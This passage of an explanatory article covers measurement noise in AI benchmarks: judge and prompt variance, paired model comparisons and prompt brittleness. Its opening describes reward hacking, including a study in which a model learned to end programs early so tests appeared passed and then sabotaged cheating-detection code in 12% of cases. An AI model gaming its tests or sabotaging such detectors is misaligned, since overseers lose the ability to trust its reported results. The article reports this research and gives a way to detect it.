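| 5 | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 | 95% | 98% | 2% |

Before training, the faulty test overstates the model's success by only 2 points. After ten rounds, the model solves almost nothing but has a nearly perfect recorded score. Real training also improves the model's genuine solutions, so the decline would usually be slower, but training still favors the trick as long as it passes the test more often than they do.

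*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes this as a failure that developers can't detect from their own measurements, because the reward rises just as it would in successful training. The paper also gives an example in which the grader was not at fault. A mistake in one line of code in TRL, a widely used training library, caused incorrect updates to the model, yet the training curves looked normal. A contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with a published specification.

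In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues measured how a model changes when training rewards it for cheating. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, took a pretrained model and gave it documents about ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on real programming tasks with tests they knew could be cheated. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to have passed. The model learned to cheat, and its behavior also changed outside the training tasks. When the researchers asked it to write code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

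The experiment shows that faulty tests can cause bad outputs on tasks those tests never graded. The researchers deliberately chose vulnerable tasks and taught the model the tricks, so the 12% isn't an estimate for ordinary training.

A developer can look for the problem during training by taking a random sample of outputs and either regrading them with tests not used to compute the reward or having programmers read them. If the reward keeps rising while these results get worse, the model is probably learning to exploit the grader.

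## How much of a benchmark score is measurement noise

Even if every answer key is right, a score depends on which questions the testers chose, how they worded the instructions and, if a model graded the answers, which model they used. Published error bars usually cover only some of these choices. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates the effects of these choices together and calls the result total evaluation error.

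The method comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements of human behaviour. A generalizability study varies several factors at once, such as questions and raters, and estimates how much variance each contributes. A decision study then uses these estimates to predict how precise a different design would be, for example one with fewer questions and more raters.

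### A term for each source of variation

Suppose several judge models decide whether a chatbot's responses are safe. Each judge rates every response with several wordings of the grading instructions, at several temperatures, and more than once. Messing writes a single rating as

Y = μ + αᵢ + φᵥ + τₕ + λₘ + (αφ)ᵢᵥ + (ατ)ᵢₕ + (φτ)ᵥₕ + (αλ)ᵢₘ + (φλ)ᵥₘ + ε + ρ,

where μ is the overall average. The last column of the table gives the number that divides each term's variance when the tester averages over N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats at one temperature.

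| Term | Meaning | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| αᵢ | Some items get higher ratings than others | N |
| φᵥ | One wording makes all ratings stricter | V |
| τₕ | Ratings shift with temperature | constant at one temperature |
| λₘ | One judge is stricter than the others | M |
| (αφ)ᵢᵥ | Wording matters more for some items | N × V |
| (ατ)ᵢₕ | Temperature matters more for some items | N |
| (φτ)ᵥₕ | Temperature matters more with some wordings | V |
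| (αλ)ᵢₘ | Judges disagree about particular items | N × M |
| (φλ)ᵥₘ | A wording makes some judges stricter but not others | V × M |
| ε | More complicated interactions | N × V × M |
| ρ | A judge rates the same item differently on a repeat | N × V × M × R |

Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines random and fixed effects. Messing treats items and wordings as random draws from a larger set, since a tester could have written others. Temperatures and judges are fixed, because testers usually choose them deliberately.

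### Why more questions can make an error bar worse

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 · s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the individual ratings. Adding items increases N and narrows the interval, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a strict judge or an unusual wording.

Suppose half the items get a 1 and half get a 0, and the choice of judge and wording shifts the whole score with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the tester uses one judge and one wording, the usual interval contains the average over all judges and wordings less often as the test grows.

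| Items | Standard error from items | Full standard error | Intervals that contain the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5.4 points | 93% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 2.2 points | 62% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 2.1 points | 37% |

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three judge models rated 4,676 of these matches, each using five prompts. With 100 matches, the usual confidence interval from one judge and one prompt was reasonably accurate. With 2,000 matches, it contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

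The narrow interval is fine for anyone who only wants to know how this judge, with this prompt, would rate more matches. Messing's interval is wider than necessary when the panel's judges and prompts are the only ones of interest. It allows for judges and prompts outside the panel, so it contains the panel's own average 99% to 100% of the time.

Developers can also exploit this noise. Messing cites earlier work documenting that Llama 4's developer tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best scorer. If 27 variants are equally good, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. Messing projects that, with 3,464 votes per model, selecting the best of 27 adds about 10 points to an Arena rating based on human votes. It would add 41 points if a single judge model with one prompt replaced the voters, but only 7 if the rating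 averaged three judges and five prompts.

### Judges on a safety test and questions on a knowledge test

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Messing gave 36 of its demonstration prompts to four models (GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1). After three exclusions, three judge models rated the remaining 141 items. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and most disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate.

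The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between items in the same hazard category contributed 20.8%. Wording contributed less than 0.5% by itself but 12.4% through its interaction with the judge, so a wording that made one judge stricter often didn't affect another in the same way.

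These shares depend heavily on the experiment's design. The next table recalculates the four main components for other designs, on the assumption that the published shares describe the full experiment with five prompts and three judges. It sets the published total at 100 and omits the smaller components.

| | 141 items, 5 prompts, 3 judges | 141 items, 1 prompt, 1 judge | 1,410 items, 1 prompt, 1 judge | 141 items, 3 prompts, 3 judges |
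|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8 | 131.4 | 131.4 | 43.8 |
| Prompt by judge | 12.4 | 186.0 | 186.0 | 20.7 |
| Item by judge | 16.7 | 50.1 | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| Item | 20.8 | 20.8 | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Sum | 93.7 | 388.3 | 324.5 | 102.0 |

With one prompt and one judge, the interaction between prompt and judge becomes the largest component of the variance. Using ten times as many items would reduce the standard error, the square root of the variance, by only about 9%. Using three prompts and three judges costs nine times as much as using one of each and reduces the standard error by 49%, which agrees with Messing's projection. The full experiment, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats, costs 120 times as much and reduces the standard error by only another 5%.

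Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges differ in general, but the result doesn't depend on any one of them. When Messing left one out, the terms involving judges still accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance. The result doesn't describe how AILuminate works today, because since version 1.2 MLCommons has used its own trained evaluator, which always gives the same response the same rating. MLCommons paid Messing's salary for this work.

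MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, so the model term λₘ stands for the model taking the test. Differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance, and differences between subjects accounted for 7.7%. Another 10.5% came from some questions being harder for some models than for others. The prompt terms together contributed 2.7%, and average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings.

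The best way to spend a fixed budget therefore differs between the two tests. On MMLU, a tester should first add questions. At every budget, asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from Messing's allocation. Once the tester has used every available question, adding wordings helps more than repeating the same one. With large budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with using a single wording, although the remaining error was probably small anyway, since the four wordings differed by only 1.4 points on average.

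### Accuracy on this benchmark and on questions like these

An error bar also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, a guide to the statistics of AI tests. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the guide, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents.

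A company that wants a model to fill in its 200 standard forms needs benchmark accuracy, because those forms are the whole task. Only prediction variance matters, and repeating the test reduces it. A hospital that uses 200 medical questions to predict how a model will answer its patients needs generalized accuracy, so it also has to allow for item variance, which repeating the test can't reduce. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

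The usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives an interval that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that a mixed model could estimate generalized accuracy more precisely than simple averages. It does this by making more assumptions about how questions and AI models behave, so testers have to check that they fit the data.

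Mixed models can also reveal differences that averages hide. A set of models scored about 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. One task involves answering questions about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more between table questions. In that respect, the table task resembles System A, which always fails the same questions, and the logic task is closer to System B, which fails unpredictably.

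### Comparing two models on the same questions

People often care less about a model's exact score than about whether it is better than another model. Wang argues that testers waste much of their data in such comparisons by ignoring that both models answered the same questions.

Let A and B be the marks of two models on a randomly chosen question. The variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

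The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Only a paired comparison includes it. Suppose A gets 50 of 100 questions right and B gets 52. If B gets A's 50 right and two more, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points. If instead B alone is right on 26 questions and A alone on 24, the standard error is 7.1 points. An unpaired test would give 7.1 points in both cases.

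Wang's main example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of one model's score is about 4 points. In an unpaired comparison of two models, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, because both scores are uncertain. The difference must exceed 1.96 times that standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level.

| Comparison | Smallest difference that is significant |
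|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and averaging work well together because they reduce different kinds of variance. Current models tend to do badly on the same questions, so pairing removes much of the item variance. Pairing leaves the random differences between one answer and the next, which averaging reduces.

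Across many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that prediction variance usually exceeded item variance in paired comparisons. In one training experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from items was about a sixth of that from predictions. Averaging 36 answers per problem would let the researchers detect an effect about a quarter the size of the smallest one they could detect with a single answer per problem. But the balance depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction variance was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and item variance was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

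This differs from Messing's result on MMLU, where the questions were the main source of noise and repeated answers hardly helped, because Messing estimates an average score and Wang estimates a difference between models. The difficulty of the questions fully affects an average score but mostly cancels out when two models are compared. A tester may therefore need new questions to measure how good a model is, but repeated answers to find out whether it is better than a similar one.

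Wang finds that when each model answers each question once, the paired variance is usually close to a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. This gives a quick way to check a result. On a 500-question test with scores around 80%, the standard error of a difference is about 1.8 points, so two models need to differ by about 3.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Wang's data all come from tests that mark answers as right or wrong, so the rule may not hold for other kinds of grading.

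A significant paired difference can still depend on the prompt or the scaffold. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using results for 17 models in six scaffolds. The effect of a scaffold on a particular model's score, beyond its average effect across models, had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these effects are independent, their contribution to the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 5 points. A lead of less than about 10 points in one scaffold could therefore be due to the scaffold, no matter how many tasks the test contains.

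The benchmark's published intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's intervals clearly separate none of the pairs.

### Why studies disagree about wording

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models tested and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On MMLU, the share was over half. These shares are far larger than Messing's 2.7%, but the two studies changed different things and divided different total variances.

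Messing compared a few versions of the instructions that asked for the same answer format. Romanou and colleagues also added typos, deleted words, split words and put extra quotation marks or blank lines around the text. In the samples they checked, 99.8% of the altered questions still contained all the crucial information. For each group of changes, the next table gives the drop in score from the original prompts to the worst change, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

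| Model | Changes to words | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases had little effect on most models, which fits Messing's result. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardised language may make questions easier to answer. Typos are a more realistic test for a product whose users type quickly, but testing with them reveals little about whether scores differ between clean versions of the instructions.

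The second difference is that Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of individual right-or-wrong marks, while Messing divides the variance of the average score. As with the paraphrased agent tasks, a new wording can change many individual marks without changing the average. If half of the variance of individual marks comes from such independent changes, they contribute only 20% of the variance of an average over 200 questions and four wordings, because averaging over wordings divides their variance, but not the rest, by a further four.

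Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once. If an answer changed because of random sampling, they counted the change as an effect of the prompt, so the shares they attribute to prompts are upper limits. Random sampling matters less for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature zero.

A single unusual prompt can greatly change the result. Messing originally had a fifth version of the MMLU instructions, which didn't tell models to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until the software cut them off. Messing excluded this version because it changed the answer format. Counting the truncated responses as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring knowledge, but a developer who might accidentally leave out the same instruction would want to know how large the effect could be.

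Changes in wording can also alter rankings even when their average effect is modest. In Brittlebench, a single kind of change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Some of those models may have had nearly equal scores before the change, so this figure alone doesn't show how often a clearly better model would lose its lead.

### Agreement among judges is not correctness

Averaging over judges makes a score more repeatable, but it can't remove a mistake they all make. If three judges all accept a dangerous answer because it sounds polite, the judge terms in Messing's model will be small and the score will still be wrong. Messing says that the framework measures reliability, and that testers need outside evidence, such as human labels, to find out whether judges are correct. The framework also can't detect missing questions, so a toxicity test that leaves out coded hate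 speech can give a precise but incomplete result.

On Chatbot Arena, averaging across judges and prompts increased agreement with human voters. When judges rated answers on a five-point scale, one judge with one prompt agreed with the human voter in 67.0% of matches, while the average of three judges and five prompts agreed in 72.5%. When judges directly chose the better of two answers, averaging raised agreement only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

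Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, describe a case in which combining models often made results worse. They had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of American primary-school mathematics lessons. They compared these ratings with those of trained experts and with value-added measures, which estimate how much a teacher's pupils learned beyond what their earlier results predicted.

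The models' ratings agreed with each other more than with the experts' ratings. When Hardy and Kim kept only the ratings on which three models agreed, those ratings were often less aligned with pupils' learning. Giving more weight to models that scored well on tests of teaching knowledge didn't help either.

Hardy and Kim also divided up the variance in the models' error, measured as the squared difference between their ratings and the learning measure. The choice of model accounted for about 7% of this variance and the prompt for 2%, although the interval for prompts ran from 0% to 58%. The interaction of model, rubric item and lesson accounted for 19%, and that of model, prompt and lesson for 14%. No model or prompt was consistently much better than the others, so switching models or prompts would not reliably reduce the error.

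They suggest that the models share these errors because the models learned from similar text. This is plausible but untested, since they didn't vary the pretraining. The models also read transcripts while the experts watched videos, so missing visual information could partly explain why the models agreed with each other and disagreed with the experts. Value-added measures are themselves noisy estimates of what a teacher contributed.

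### Estimating all four sources together

No published study seems to estimate the contributions of data, training, inference and evaluation in one experiment. Existing studies cover two or three of them and usually don't separate what the training data contains from how developers used it.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest analysis, covering the scores of more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, mainly because some benchmarks are harder than others. The person or organisation that submitted the model accounted for 8.6%, the architecture for 4.2%, and the type of model, such as pretrained or chat-tuned, for 1.9%. Interactions and unexplained variation made up the rest.

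The contributor's share combines the effects of data and training, since contributors differ in their text, computing power and fine-tuning methods. Nobody assigned data or methods to contributors at random, so the 8.6% doesn't measure the causal effect of either.

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by an estimate of general ability that adjusts for contributor and type of model. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. The researchers attribute this change to noise at the top of the leaderboard. But some of it may reflect real skills, because the estimate leaves out abilities that only one benchmark measures, such as following precise formatting instructions.

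Controlled experiments can separate causes better, but they cover fewer of them. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained an image generator, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the data or only the random noise used in training. They measured FID, a score for how closely generated images resemble real ones. Its standard deviation was 0.22 when only data order varied and 0.34 when only training noise varied. Drawing new images from a finished model gave a standard deviation of about 0.15.

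If the three training sources were independent, their variances would add, giving a combined standard deviation of about 0.50. Varying all three together gave 0.44, which the paper presents as evidence that they interact. But with about 25 training runs, the estimate of a standard deviation is uncertain by about 14%, which is as large as the discrepancy, so chance could explain it. The experiment also varied only the order of the training images, not the images themselves, so it can't show the effect of using different ones.

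*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a language model fine-tuning project that used a 1,000-question test. The choice of questions implied an uncertainty of ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. An error bar calculated from the questions alone would have missed the larger source of uncertainty about the training recipe. But this is one project with few runs, so the ratio may be very different elsewhere.

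Wang's data also show that the effect of the training seed varies between tests. Models that differed only in their training seed had significantly different scores more often than expected by chance on one question-answering test, but less often on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

The main obstacle to a fuller experiment is the expense of training large models with several seeds. As a substitute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the spread of scores among the last versions saved from a single training run. But those versions share the same starting weights and most of their training history, so they may differ less than models from separate runs.

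With small models, a researcher could train on two versions of the data with five seeds each, have all ten models answer the same questions under several prompts and sampling settings, and have several judges grade the saved answers. The ten training runs would account for nearly all the cost. Even then, the estimate of the data's contribution would describe only the difference between those two versions. A tester can draw more questions or judges from a reasonably clear set of alternatives, but there is no obvious set of alternative training datasets to draw from.
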